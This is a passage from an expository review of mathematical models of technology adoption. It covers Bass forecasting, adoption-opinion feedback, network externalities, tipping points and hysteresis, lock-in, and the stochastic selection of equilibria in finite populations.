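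That is only 1% of the market, but it can take a long time to reach. When contact drives nearly all adoption, the number of adopters grows like e^(qt), so reaching N^(2/3) takes two-thirds as long as reaching the peak, when the number of adopters is comparable to N. Baek and colleagues therefore conclude that no unbiased method can estimate the final market accurately until at least two-thirds of the time to the peak has passed. They found the same pattern in data on Amazon products and COVID-19 infections. The rate of imitation is much easier to estimate, so a forecaster may know how fast a product is spreading long before knowing how many people will eventually adopt it.

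The limit is looser when p is large, because spontaneous buyers quickly supply the necessary data. But the calculation includes only the randomness of individual adoptions, and real sales also depend on prices and the economy. *Predicting future insurance markets* (2026) warns that every common way of fitting the Bass model is unreliable early on, and uses a Bayesian version to simulate a range of possible paths. Outside information about N, such as the number of households that could use the product, helps more than improving the fitting method.

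*Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) shows how poorly a Bass model can forecast when it is fitted to early data. The model's forecasts for later quarters missed by 47% on average, compared with 16% for a model of forward-looking household decisions. The fitted values of p and q imply that sales would peak about 24 years after the start, so the data covered only the early part of the S-curve. The household model also used more detailed information, so the early data may not explain the whole gap in accuracy.

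### When adoption and opinion affect each other

The Bass model treats q as fixed, but people's willingness to adopt may change as they see a product in use. Alutto, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Control Strategies for Sustaining Innovation Adoption on Multilayer Social Networks*, divide a population into communities, each with an average opinion o of the product between 0 and 1. People are susceptible (they might adopt), adopters or dissatisfied. In each time step:

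- Susceptible people adopt at a rate β·o multiplied by the adoption share among their contacts.
- Adopters become dissatisfied at a rate δ, whatever the local opinion.
- Susceptible people turn against the product without trying it at a rate θ(1 − o).
- Dissatisfied people become susceptible again at a rate γ·o.

In the model, a community's next opinion is a weighted average of its initial opinion, the current opinions of the communities it listens to, and the adoption it observes. The model is deterministic and assumes fixed networks through which adoption can reach every community, directly or indirectly.

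While adoption is rare, a matrix M gives the next step's adoption in every community from the current adoption in all of them. Applying M repeatedly comes to multiply adoption by a constant factor per step. This factor is the spectral radius of M, its largest eigenvalue in absolute size. *Model Predictive Control for Coupled Adoption-Opinion Dynamics* (2026) calls it an opinion-dependent reproduction number. For a single community, it is

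1 − δ + β·o·s

where s = γo/(γo + θ(1 − o)) is the susceptible share before anyone adopts. Adoption grows if β·o·s is greater than δ, which is the condition q > μ with opinions and dissatisfaction added.

Because adoption improves opinions, the radius changes as the product spreads. Alutto and colleagues prove that if the radius is above 1 even at the opinions people hold when nobody has adopted, the state without adopters is unstable and a state with lasting adoption exists. They also prove that if the radius is below 1 even at the opinions people would hold if everyone had adopted, adoption dies out from any starting point.

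Between these extremes, a critical mass can return. One example is a single community with β = γ = 0.8, θ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, where opinion settles at 0.08 + 0.6a when the adoption share is a. With almost no adopters, the radius is 0.98, so a small launch fails. But there is also an unstable equilibrium at about 8.5% adoption and a stable one at about 79%. A large enough launch improves opinions enough to sustain itself, and this feedback creates a critical mass that contact alone would not produce here. The exact size needed also depends on initial opinions and on how many people are dissatisfied.

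Alutto and colleagues used the model to compare three policies: improving opinions, encouraging adoption with incentives such as subsidies, and reducing dissatisfaction among users. A controller planned ten steps ahead, applied the first step of the plan and then planned again. In a simulation of ten communities where adoption would otherwise have died out, these were the results:

| Policy | Final adoption |
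|---|---|
| Improving opinions | 61% |
| Encouraging adoption | 26% |
| Reducing dissatisfaction | 89% |

Incentives did worst because they brought in new users without making them more likely to stay, and about half the population ended up dissatisfied. The ranking comes from a single set of random parameters and assumes that one unit of each policy costs the same, although persuading people to try a product may be far cheaper than fixing it. *Modeling and Control of Sustainable Transitions through Opinion-Behavior Coupling in Heterogeneous Networks* (2025) makes the model more realistic by grouping people by social group and by how much they travel, so that adopters who travel more influence more people.

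### Competing technologies

Dissatisfied users matter even more when they can switch to a rival. *On a Coupled Adoption-Opinion Framework for Competing Innovations* (Alutto, Dabbene and colleagues, 2026) models two technologies and assumes that people who become dissatisfied with one can only move to the other. Once anyone has adopted, the only possible equilibrium has both technologies in use in every community.

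The market shares follow from a simple balance. Everyone who leaves technology 1 eventually joins technology 2, and vice versa, so at equilibrium the two flows must be equal:

δ₁a₁ = δ₂a₂

A technology that loses 10% of its users per step therefore ends up with half as many users as one that loses 5%. Marketing and opinions affect how many people use either technology at a given time, but not this ratio. In simulations with 50 communities, an aggressively marketed product took an early lead and then lost it to a better one, even when the better one arrived 100 steps later. The paper does not prove that the population always reaches the equilibrium.

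Coexistence is nearly an assumption of this model. Users cannot give up both technologies, and they can switch without contact with the rival's users, so even a technology with no users would gain some of its competitor's dissatisfied customers. Coexistence in the model therefore gives little reason to expect real markets to avoid monopoly.

Alutto, Dabbene and colleagues (2026) prove in *Competition, Switching, and Control in Coupled Adoption-Opinion Dynamics* that, with three or more technologies, an equilibrium with all of them in use exists if each one dissatisfies some of its users. If only one technology in a community never dissatisfies its users, it takes over that community. They also prove that the equilibrium with all technologies in use is unique if the feedback between adoption and opinion is weak enough. In an example with stronger feedback, simulations with the same parameters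 but different early adopters ended with different market shares.

A new technology can also change the order of the existing ones. At equilibrium in one community, the number of users of technology k is proportional to

(gₖ/δₖ)·(1 − gₖ/G)

where gₖ is the rate at which dissatisfied users of any rival switch to it, and G is the sum of these rates. Suppose technology 1 has g = 0.1 and δ = 0.10, and technology 2 has g = 0.3 and δ = 0.12. Technology 1 leads with 55% of users because it keeps them longer. If a third technology enters with g = 0.2 and δ = 0.20, and opinions stay fixed, the shares become 30%, 45% and 24%. The entrant comes last but puts technology 2 ahead, because most of the entrant's dissatisfied users prefer it. Alutto and colleagues note that Windows Mobile and BlackBerry changed places as the iPhone's system expanded in 2007 and 2008, though they do not claim that its entry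 was the cause. They have not yet fitted the model to data.

In their analysis of advertising, a campaign has a fixed budget and aims to maximise one technology's users on a particular date. The computed plan concentrates spending near the end, because people who adopt early have more time to become dissatisfied and switch. The method does not guarantee that this plan is the best possible.

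## Noisy choice when benefits grow with the number of users

The Bass model suits products whose usefulness doesn't depend on how many people have them. But a telephone is useless to its first owner and becomes more useful as other people get one. Economists call products like this network goods, and they call each new user's effect on the others a network externality, because people deciding whether to join don't count the benefit to everyone who could then phone them.

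### Zero use and high use at the same price

In 1974 Jeffrey Rohlfs, an economist at Bell Laboratories, analysed demand for a communications service, with video calling in mind. Schmalensee (2011) points out in *Jeffrey Rohlfs' 1974 Model of Facebook* that customers could then only rent telephone equipment and could leave at little cost. They therefore did not need to predict the service's future and could respond to the number of current users.

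In Rohlfs's main example, each person has a value w, the price they would pay if everyone subscribed. If only a share x subscribes, they would pay wx. The values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, so at a price p the response curve is

F(x) = 1 − p/(100x)

when x is above p/100, and zero otherwise. A positive share reproduces itself when

p = 100x(1 − x)

At a price of 16, the solutions are 20% and 80%. As in the app example with m = 0.4, the lower solution is the critical mass, the higher one is the high fixed point, and zero is also stable.

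The highest price a network can sustain is 25, with half the population subscribing. Above that price, use falls to zero, even though three-quarters of people would pay more than 25 for a service that everyone used. The people who value the service least leave, which makes it worth less to those who remain, so more of them leave.

A seller with no running costs who knew this curve would earn the most by charging about 22, and two-thirds of the population would subscribe. But raising that price by 12.5% would reach the fold, and any larger increase would make the network collapse. The most profitable price is therefore risky if the seller has slightly overestimated demand.

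Rohlfs suggested launching the service by giving it away for a limited time to a carefully chosen group, or by starting with a low price and raising it. When a fraction x of people subscribe, the network keeps growing as long as the price is below 100x(1 − x), which is 9 when 10% subscribe. Both methods require the seller to know how much people value the service, and Rohlfs warned that the promotion could be ruinously expensive. Starting with small groups whose members mainly want to talk to each other may be cheaper. Schmalensee compares this with Facebook, which launched first in universities.

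When several firms sell network goods, their customers also have to consider whether the products work together. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) includes indirect benefits of a larger network, such as the wider choice of software for a popular computer. In the model, customers buy before they know how large each network will be, and in equilibrium their expectations are correct. If all products are compatible, there is one network and a single equilibrium. If they are incompatible, there can be several equilibria that differ in which firms make any sales. Customers will pay more for the product they expect to dominate, and this can be enough to make it dominate.

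Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to resist compatibility even when it would benefit society as a whole. Small firms tend to favour it, sometimes even when it costs more than it is worth.

### From noisy decisions to the tanh equation

Subscribers in Rohlfs's model never misjudge the value of the service. In 2001 the economists William Brock and Steven Durlauf analysed a model in which each decision also has a random part, perhaps because people misread a price or change their minds from day to day.

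It is convenient to replace the adoption share x with m = 2x − 1, which runs from −1 when nobody adopts to +1 when everyone does. Suppose adopting is better than not adopting by

J(m + h)

where J is the strength of the pull from other people and h is the private advantage of adopting, measured in the same units as m. The logit rule, the S-shaped formula that Macy and Evtushenko used for their erratic rioters, gives the probability of adopting as

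1 / (1 + e^(−βJ(m + h)))

where a larger β means fewer errors. Writing b = βJ/2 turns this into

½[1 + tanh(b(m + h))]

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to +1, with a slope of 1 at zero. The number b measures the strength of conformity relative to the randomness in people's decisions. People are as likely to adopt as not when m = −h, so a private advantage makes up for a shortage of other users.

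At a fixed point, the probability of adopting equals the adoption share, (1 + m)/2. Setting the two equal gives

m = tanh(b(m + h))

Away from a fixed point, the equation dx/dt = F(x) − x becomes dm/dt = tanh(b(m + h)) − m.

Suppose first that there is no private advantage, so h = 0. An even split between adopters and non-adopters, m = 0, is then always a solution, and the right-hand side has slope b at that point. If b is 1 or less, the curve crosses the diagonal only at zero, and the population always returns to an even split. If b is above 1, the curve starts out steeper than the diagonal but has to flatten before reaching 1, so it crosses the diagonal again on each side of zero. The even split is then unstable and serves as the critical mass. For b = 2, the stable states are near m = +0.96 and m = −0.96, or adoption shares of about 98% and 2%.

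### The tipping point

A small private advantage leaves all three solutions in place but moves them. The low stable state and the critical mass approach each other as h rises, and they merge when the curve touches the diagonal with a slope of 1. The slope of tanh(b(m + h)) at a fixed point is b(1 − m²), so this happens at m = −s, where

s = √(1 − 1/b)

Putting m = −s into the fixed-point equation gives −s = tanh(b(h − s)). Applying the inverse function, artanh, to both sides and solving for h gives the tipping point

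h_c = s − (1/b)·artanh(s)

For b = 2, s is 0.707, artanh(s) is 0.881 and h_c is about 0.27. Low adoption can persist when h is below h_c, but above it the population moves to high adoption from any starting share. The high-adoption state likewise disappears when h falls below −0.27.

The required advantage grows with b. It is 0.05 for b = 1.2, 0.61 for b = 5 and 0.77 for b = 10, and it approaches 1 as errors become very rare. A value of 1 means that adopting has to be worthwhile even for someone surrounded entirely by non-adopters. Bouchaud (2012), in *Crises and collective socio-economic phenomena*, gives the example of solar heating whose cost steadily falls. If people make few errors, almost nobody switches until the cost reaches zero, although the community would have been better off switching much earlier. Adoption then rises sharply while the share of adopters is still tiny, whereas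 in a contact model it spreads fastest when about half the population has adopted. Bouchaud adds that households can't easily switch between heating systems, so the model is better suited to reversible choices such as opinions or safe driving.

### A subsidy that rises and is withdrawn

Suppose a product has a private disadvantage of 0.5 and b = 2. A government introduces a subsidy, raises it slowly to 0.8, and then slowly withdraws it. The private advantage is the subsidy minus 0.5.

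| Subsidy | Private advantage h | Adoption while the subsidy rises | Adoption while it falls | Critical mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 0.3% | 0.3% | none |
| 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.7% | 90% | 79% |
| 0.50 | 0 | 2% | 98% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 10% | 99% | 21% |
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 99% | 99% | none |

Adoption follows a hysteresis loop as the subsidy rises and then falls. It climbs slowly to 15% as the subsidy approaches 0.77, then jumps to 99%. As the subsidy falls, adoption stays above 85% until the subsidy reaches about 0.23, then drops below 1%.

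In this example, the government can eventually cut the subsidy by more than two-thirds, but it can't end it. If the product's private disadvantage were less than 0.27, the government could end the subsidy because the high state would persist without it. A temporary subsidy therefore has a permanent effect only if the private disadvantage is small enough.

Other models with this kind of feedback produce similar loops. In *Heterogeneity and Increasing Returns May Drive Socio-Economic Transitions* (2007), the price of a green car must fall to almost 0.7, in the model's units, before the car takes over the market. The price can then rise to almost 1.3 before the car loses its dominance.

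*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) adds a second variable, the average skill of the population, which is lower at equilibria with more adoption. Skill also goes through a loop as the benefit of adopting AI rises and falls. The outcome depends on the starting levels of both skill and adoption, so the critical mass is no longer a single share of adopters. These loops assume that the benefit changes slowly compared with people's decisions. In a finite population, random fluctuations can also trigger a jump before the benefit reaches the tipping point.

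A private seller sets the price to maximize profit, unlike a government with a planned subsidy. In *Monopoly Market with Externality*, Nadal, Phan and colleagues (2003) studied a monopolist who knows the demand curve. If social influence is strong enough, a slight fall in production costs can make the most profitable strategy switch from a high price with few buyers to a low price with many. Adoption can therefore rise abruptly because the seller changes strategy, even when costs and tastes have changed only slightly.

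### The same equation in magnets

Physicists know m = tanh(b(m + h)) as the Curie–Weiss equation, the mean-field version of the Ising model. In this simple model of iron, each atom points up or down, m is the net magnetisation, h is an outside magnetic field and 1/b is the temperature. When b is above 1, the iron is cold enough to stay magnetised after the field is switched off. According to *Emergence* (2025), the physicist Wolfgang Weidlich derived the equation for social choices before Brock and Durlauf did so for economics.

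In this equation, adoption can change smoothly or abruptly. If h stays at zero and b rises slowly through 1, the two stable states separate gradually. At b = 1.01, they are at adoption shares of only about 41% and 59%. Adoption jumps when b is already above 1 and h passes a tipping point.

Just below b = 1, adoption does not jump, but social influence greatly amplifies small changes. With b = 0.9, a private advantage of 0.01 raises adoption from 50% to about 54%, roughly ten times the increase if people ignored one another. A large response to a small price cut therefore does not prove that a population has two stable states.

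### Fixed differences and random errors

In Brock and Durlauf's model, people have the same underlying preferences and differ only in their random errors, whereas in Granovetter's model they have lasting differences and make no errors. Granovetter's model corresponds to the random-field Ising model from physics at zero temperature, in which every atom has its own fixed local field. Bouchaud shows that it is a special case of this physics model in which the outside incentive doesn't change.

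The two sources of variation can produce exactly the same response curve. If fixed preferences follow a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, the share of people who prefer to adopt is again ½[1 + tanh(b(m + h))]. Gordon, Nadal and colleagues (2007), in *Discrete Choices under Social Influence*, give three conditions for the two models to have the same equilibria:

- The spread of fixed preferences must match the probabilities in the noisy decision rule.
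- People making noisy decisions must repeatedly respond to the current level of adoption, without looking ahead.
- The population must be infinite.

Their analysis also assumes that everyone responds to everyone else. Nadal and colleagues note that the equilibria generally differ when people respond only to some others.

Fixed preferences and noisy decisions can produce the same adoption share but different individual behavior. In the high state with b = 2 and no private advantage, about 2% of people are non-adopters at any time. If preferences are fixed, these are always the same people, whereas if decisions are noisy, everyone spends about 2% of their time as a non-adopter. Researchers can tell these cases apart using records that follow the same people over time, but not from total sales or membership figures.

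The populations also respond differently to a rising subsidy. With fixed preferences, people join in order of eagerness and nobody leaves while the subsidy is rising. Growth comes in bursts, which Bouchaud calls avalanches. As in Fontanari's model, if each new adopter persuades n others, a burst contains 1/(1 − n) people on average, or ten people when n = 0.9. Most bursts are much smaller and a few are far larger, so a small change in the subsidy can set off a large burst. With noisy decisions, people keep joining and leaving even when the subsidy is constant, and a finite population will eventually move from one stable state to the other, though this can take an extremely long time.

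People differ from one another and make errors. Dong and Wu include both in their model of financial institutions by applying the logit rule separately at each level of cost and averaging the results. Bouchaud finds that enough of either kind of variation removes the jumps. If preferences are normally distributed and people make no errors, jumps can occur only if the incentive to adopt is more than about 2.5 standard deviations of preferences higher when everyone has adopted than when no one has.

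The random-field model also predicts that when imitation is almost strong enough to cause a jump, the peak speed of a change is proportional to its duration raised to the power −2/3. A shift that takes an eighth of the time should then be four times as fast at its peak, compared with eight times if people decide independently. *Theory of collective opinion shifts* reports surprisingly good agreement between this prediction and data. The test doesn't require measurements of individual preferences, but it can't show directly who influenced whom.

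### Lock-in and inferior standards

If two stable states exist, a population could settle on the worse one. The economist W. Brian Arthur made this argument in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, people arrive one at a time in random order and choose permanently between technologies A and B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more attractive as more people use it.

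Suppose a person's natural preference is worth as much as ten extra users. While neither technology leads by more than ten, everyone follows their own preference, and each new adopter is equally likely to move A's lead over B up or down by one. Once either technology leads by 11, even people who prefer the other one choose the leader, and the lead can only grow. Reaching that lead takes 121 adopters on average. Chance in the choices of the first hundred or so people can therefore decide which technology wins a market of millions, and A and B are equally likely to win.

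Arthur also showed how the worse technology could win without any luck. In one example, A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 for every ten people who have adopted it, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. The first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the next person, so nobody has a reason to be the first to choose B. Yet if the first 100 people had all chosen B, B would be worth 34 to the next user, compared with 20 for A after 100 adoptions.

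The best-known supposed example is the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that it had survived because typists and employers had already invested in it. He cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak layout paid for itself within days. In 1990 Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that the navy's study was badly designed and that Dvorak had apparently been involved in it. They pointed to a 1956 test for the US government in which typists given further practice on QWERTY improved more than those retrained on Dvorak. They also argued that the owner of a better technology has a reason to subsidise its first users. Arthur's model leaves out this possibility because nobody owns either technology.

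Schmalensee adds that lock-in is much less likely when people can switch easily or use several networks at once. MySpace had an early lead among social networks, but Facebook almost completely displaced it. Arthur's assumption that choices are permanent suits expensive equipment better than a free website.

The tanh equation can be used to compare these cases if x is the share of people using the new standard and h is its advantage in quality. When b is 1 or less, the better standard always ends up with more users. When b = 2, the inferior old standard can survive, but only if the new one's advantage is below 0.27. Typing tests measure the difference in quality between two keyboards, but they don't measure b, which depends on how much people gain from using the same layout as everyone else.

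## Random fluctuations and long-run outcomes in finite populations

According to the tanh equation, a population with b = 2 can keep an inferior standard forever. In a finite population, however, enough people could eventually err in the same direction to carry adoption past the critical mass. Whether this matters depends on how long it takes and whether chance makes one state more likely than the other.

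### How closely a population follows the equation

In 1970, the mathematician Thomas Kurtz proved a version of the limit theorem used to derive dx/dt = F(x) − x, according to *Sample Path Large Deviations for Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (2015). The theorem applies when the rates at which people switch depend smoothly on the current shares. Over a fixed period, the adoption share follows the equation apart from roughly normally distributed deviations of order 1/√N, as *Strong Gaussian approximation of metastable density-dependent Markov chains on large time scales* (2020) summarises the result.

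Their size also depends on the slope of the response curve. If everyone follows the same noisy rule, the standard deviation of the adoption share around a stable fixed point x with slope s is about

√( x(1 − x) / (N(1 − s)) )

For the app in a city of 10,000, the standard deviation is 0.5 percentage points at the 80% fixed point, where the slope is 0.4. When the median threshold rises to 0.49, just short of the fold, the slope is 0.8 and the standard deviation roughly doubles to 1.1 points, because the pull back toward the fixed point is weaker.

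The strongest version of the theorem for games, according to *Differential Equation Approximations for Population Games using Elementary Probability* (2023), comes from Benaïm and Weibull (2003), in *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*. They proved that the probability of straying from the predicted path by more than ε at any time during a fixed period is at most a constant multiple of

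e^(−cε²N)

where c is a positive number that does not depend on N or ε. Doubling the population squares this factor, so 1 in 100 becomes 1 in 10,000.

The theorem is less helpful for a population that starts at its critical mass. In the app example, the slope there is 1.6, so deviations grow like e^(0.6t). In a city of a million, a chance deviation of 0.1 percentage points grows to roughly 10 points within eight months. In practice, the app soon takes off or fails, depending on chance, even though the equation predicts that adoption stays at 20%.

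The theorem also covers only a fixed period. If N is large enough, a population near a stable state will almost certainly still be there in ten years, but the theorem doesn't establish what happens as time goes on with N fixed. Benaïm and Weibull showed that the time until the population leaves the neighbourhood of a stable state grows exponentially with N. The population may still eventually leave for good, a possibility they call metastability. A metastable state lasts a long time before random fluctuations end it. For example, if people only copy options that someone else is using, and any option still in competition can lose users, everyone eventually ends up using the same option permanently, even though the equation may predict that both options survive.

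### The barrier between two stable states

Suppose n of N people have adopted. The number of adopters rises by one at rate (N − n)F(n/N) and falls by one at rate n(1 − F(n/N)). This is a birth-death chain, a process that moves up or down one step at a time.

Over a very long time, the chain must step from n to n + 1 as often as it steps back. The fraction of time it spends at n + 1, divided by the fraction it spends at n, therefore equals the upward rate from n divided by the downward rate from n + 1. Multiplying these ratios together shows that, in a large population, the time spent at share x is roughly proportional to e^(−N·V(x)), where V is the function with slope

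V′(x) = ln[ x(1 − F(x)) / ((1 − x)F(x)) ]

V slopes down where F(x) is above x and up where F(x) is below x, so it has a valley at each stable fixed point and a peak at the critical mass. *Metastable states, quasi-stationary distributions and soft measures* (2011) describes the magnetic version of this process as a random walk in a double well.

The barrier is the height of V at the critical mass minus its height at the stable state. To escape the stable state, the population has to reach the critical mass while the response curve pulls it back, and the average time this takes grows like e^(N × barrier).

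For the tanh model, V has an explicit formula. In terms of m = 2x − 1,

V = x·ln x + (1 − x)·ln(1 − x) − ½bm² − bhm

The first two terms reflect the number of ways to choose who adopts, which is greatest at an even split. The other two reflect conformity and the private advantage of adopting. *Glauber dynamics on the Erdős-Rényi random graph* (den Hollander and Jovanovski, 2019) gives the same function, apart from a factor of b, as the free energy of a magnet.

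When b = 2 and h = 0, V is −0.693 at the even split and −1.020 at the two stable states, so the barrier is 0.327 per agent. The table shows the average time for adoption to rise from zero to one half when each agent reconsiders once a month.

| Population | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 20 | 720 years |
| 50 | 12 million years |
| 1,000 | about 10^142 years |

From one half, adoption is as likely to fall back as to continue upward, so a complete switch takes about twice as long.

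The wait shortens only in proportion to how often people reconsider their choices. If they reconsidered every minute, a group of 20 would need about six days and a group of 50 about 280 years. Small changes to the rule also matter little. For example, if people ignored their own current choice when judging how many others had adopted, the waits would be about a third as long, but the exponent would be the same.

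A private advantage of h = 0.2, still short of the tipping point at 0.27, lowers the barrier for leaving the low state to only 0.039. A group of 100 would then reach the critical mass after roughly 40 years, compared with more than 10^14 years at h = 0. But a group of 1,000 would still need more than 10^16 years. Random errors can make a large population tip early only if it is already very close to the tipping point.

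Den Hollander and Jovanovski note that in large populations, the crossing time divided by its average follows an exponential distribution. A group that has kept the old standard for a century is therefore no more likely to switch next year than a group that adopted it recently.

### The technology that errors favour

At h = 0, the two states are equally hard to leave. Otherwise, the population spends most of its time in the state with the deeper valley, and nearly all of its time there if the population is large. Two papers used this idea to choose between equilibria. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993), people tend to move to whichever option is doing better, but occasional "mutations" change their choices at random. In *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993), people respond to incomplete information about past choices and sometimes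 make mistakes. As mistakes become rare, the population typically spends almost all its time at one equilibrium, which Young called stochastically stable.

This equilibrium isn't always the best. Suppose people exchange documents using either an old or a new program. The old program can open a simplified version of new files, but the new program can't open old files. The table gives each person's payoff from an exchange.

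| | Partner uses the new program | Partner uses the old program |
|---|---|---|
| Own program is new | 5 | 0 |
| Own program is old | 3 | 4 |

Everyone would be better off if they all used the new program than if they all used the old one, which makes the new program *payoff-dominant*. If a share x of people use the new program, it is worth 5x on average, while the old program is worth 3x + 4(1 − x), or 4 − x. The new program is worth more than the old one only if more than two-thirds of people use it.

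In a group of ten, seven people must switch by mistake at the same time to move the group from the old program to the new one. Moving it back takes only four simultaneous mistakes. If everyone chooses the better option each month but errs 1% of the time, the chance of moving to the new program in a given month is about one in 860 billion, and the chance of moving back is about one in 500,000. The group therefore spends about 1.7 million times as long on the old program as on the new one.

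The old program wins because it is *risk-dominant*, meaning it is the better choice for someone who thinks others are equally likely to use either program. If others split evenly, the old program is worth 3.5 and the new one 2.5. In a two-option game like this one, the risk-dominant option is also the one that more users must abandon before the rest want to switch.

If neither program could open the other's files, the new one would be worth 2.5 in a population split evenly between them, and the old one 2. The better technology is always selected when users of different technologies gain nothing from each other. An inferior technology can be selected only if its users gain more from mixed exchanges than users of the better one do. The maker of the new program could get it selected instead of the old one by offering a converter that made exchanges with old users worth more than 2 to its customers.

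Economists have found the same link to risk dominance under a fairly wide range of rules, according to the review *Evolutionary games on graphs*. One is the logit rule, which Lawrence Blume studied in 1993. According to *Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games* (Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues, 2011), he showed that the long-run behaviour of two-option coordination games concentrates on the risk-dominant equilibrium.

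The result still depends on how often users of each program make mistakes. Suppose users of the new program are so satisfied that they switch by mistake only 0.01% of the time, while users of the old one still do so 1% of the time. The four mistakes needed to leave the new program then become less likely than the seven needed to leave the old one, and the group spends about 55 times as long on the new program as on the old one.

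Attitudes to risk also affect which equilibrium is selected. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) studies games in which one option is payoff-dominant and the other has the better worst case, as here, where the old program guarantees at least 3. In a large population using a risk-sensitive logit rule, the selected equilibrium switches between the two at a single level of risk sensitivity. *Equilibrium transitions in finite populations of players* reports that the selected equilibrium can change several times as the population grows if people play against one randomly chosen partner at a time rather than responding to the average.

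### A network that can survive but is not selected

Everyone in the document example has the same payoffs. Dong and Wu work out long-run selection when payoffs differ. In their model, institutions choose whether to adopt a government bond as a common reference. Institution i gains bx − cᵢ from participating, where b is the bond's quality and the running costs cᵢ follow a single-peaked distribution F.

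At a positive equilibrium, the institution with the highest cost among the participants just breaks even, so its cost c equals bx. The participants are the institutions with costs up to c, so x is also F(c). Dividing one equation by the other gives b = c/F(c). The lowest quality at which a network can sustain itself is therefore

b_f = the smallest value of c/F(c)

This is the fold, and above it the smaller of the two positive equilibria is the critical mass.

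To find which equilibrium the institutions settle on in the long run, Dong and Wu assume that each institution reconsiders at random times and follows the logit rule. They define a potential, which changes by exactly an institution's own gain when that institution joins or leaves. Under the logit rule, the rate of switching from one option to the other, divided by the rate of switching back, is e^(gain/η), where η measures how erratic decisions are. The long-run share of time spent in each configuration is therefore proportional to e^(potential/η), which is called a Gibbs distribution.

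For a large population in which the institutions with the lowest costs participate, the potential per institution is

P(x) = ½bx² − C(x)

Here C(x) is the total running cost of the share x of institutions with the lowest costs. As errors become rare and the population grows, the institutions spend nearly all their time near the share with the highest potential, which is either zero or the high equilibrium.

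Increasing x slightly changes P by bx minus the cost of the next institution. P therefore adds up the gains and losses of every institution as the network grows from nothing. Below the critical mass, each new institution would lose by joining, and above it each gains until the high equilibrium is reached. The high equilibrium is selected only if the gains outweigh the losses. At b_f, no institution would gain by joining at any network size, so the total is negative. Selection therefore requires a strictly higher quality,

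b_p = the smallest value of 2C(x)/x²

Dong and Wu prove that b_p always lies between b_f and twice b_f.

Their theorem covers the app's response curve. With costs distributed as F(c) = c²/(1 + c²), the curve F(bx) equals x²/(x² + m²) with m = 1/b, so higher quality has the same effect as a lower median threshold.

| Quality b | Median threshold m | Critical mass | High equilibrium | Potential of high equilibrium | Selected in the long run |
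|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% | −0.035 | zero |
| 2.08 | 0.48 | 36% | 64% | −0.021 | zero |
| 2.18 | 0.46 | 30% | 70% | 0 | tie |
| 2.50 | 0.40 | 20% | 80% | 0.093 | high |

The network can sustain itself at a quality of 2, but the long-run distribution favours it only above about 2.18.

In Dong and Wu's application, quality depends on how much debt the government has issued. A small issue is hard to trade, while a very large one spreads the same backing over more debt. Quality therefore rises and then falls as debt grows, so the network can exist only within a range of debt levels and is selected only within a narrower range. If debt grows past the upper end of the wider range, the network collapses and the bond's price drops by the discounted value of the lost service, even though its cash payments have barely changed.

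### The order of limits

At a quality of 2.08, a network that starts with 40% of institutions is above the critical mass and grows to 64%, yet the long-run distribution has almost all its weight near zero. At a quality of 2.5, a network that starts with 10% disappears, although the long-run distribution has most of its weight near 80%.

Both predictions are correct, but they take limits in a different order. The first comes from fixing a period, letting the population grow until chance errors vanish, and then following the deterministic path to its long-run outcome. Dong and Wu prove that the finite population follows this path over any fixed period. Their error bound grows exponentially with the length of the period, so the proof doesn't extend to unlimited time. The second prediction comes from fixing the population size, allowing enough time for the population to cross between the stable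 states many times, and then letting the population grow and the errors become rare.

Running the deterministic equation for longer does not yield the long-run prediction for a finite population, even if the equation includes noisy choices. The equation averages those choices, which removes the random fluctuations that could carry adoption over the barrier between one stable level and another.

### Launching a network with temporary transfers

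The first order of limits is the one that matters for launching a network. Dong and Wu consider a transfer that pays each participating institution λbx, a fraction λ of its network benefit, which has the same effect on the institutions as raising the quality from b to (1 + λ)b.

If b = 2.5, the critical mass is 20%. A network that starts at 10% begins to grow only if the effective quality exceeds 3.33, which requires λ to be above one third. With λ = 0.5 and institutions reconsidering once a month on average, participation passes 20% in about six weeks. The government can then stop paying, though it would be wise to wait until the share is safely above 20%, because random deviations matter most near the critical mass.

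A temporary transfer can't rescue a network whose quality is below b_f, because participation would fall to zero once the payments stopped. Such a network may still be worth having, because each institution that joins creates a network externality worth bx in total to the existing members. With this benefit included, a network can produce a positive surplus at any quality above half of b_p, which is about 1.09 in the example. At b = 1.5, no network survives without transfers, but the surplus is greatest when 87% of institutions take part.

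A permanent transfer with λ = 1 pays each institution exactly the benefit it brings to others. The potential then equals the total surplus, so the long-run distribution selects the share that maximises surplus. This assumes that the government can raise the money without distorting other decisions. The government must also know the network benefit, but it doesn't need to know each institution's costs.

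### Whether the long run ever arrives

One objection to stochastic stability is that the outcome it predicts would take too long to arrive for anyone to observe it. Dong and Wu acknowledge that the expected wait grows exponentially with the population and that play need not reach the long-run outcome within a finite horizon. They cite Glenn Ellison's 1993 finding that history determines play when everyone interacts with everyone else, though interaction among a few neighbours shortens the wait.

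As errors become rarer, the selection of one equilibrium becomes sharper, but a population takes longer to reach that equilibrium and is less likely to get there in a given time. In the tanh model with h = 0, the barrier between equilibria is 0.02 per agent at b = 1.2, 0.33 at b = 2 and 1.81 at b = 5. At b = 5, the exponent in the expected waiting time is 36 even for a group of 20.

Auletta and colleagues argue that the long-run distribution becomes less appealing as a prediction when the time needed to reach it grows exponentially with the number of players. They propose describing the population by *metastable distributions*, which it reaches quickly from a given start and then stays close to for a very long time. For a large, well-mixed population, this means going back to the deterministic equation, where the starting share determines the outcome, and random errors cause only small fluctuations.

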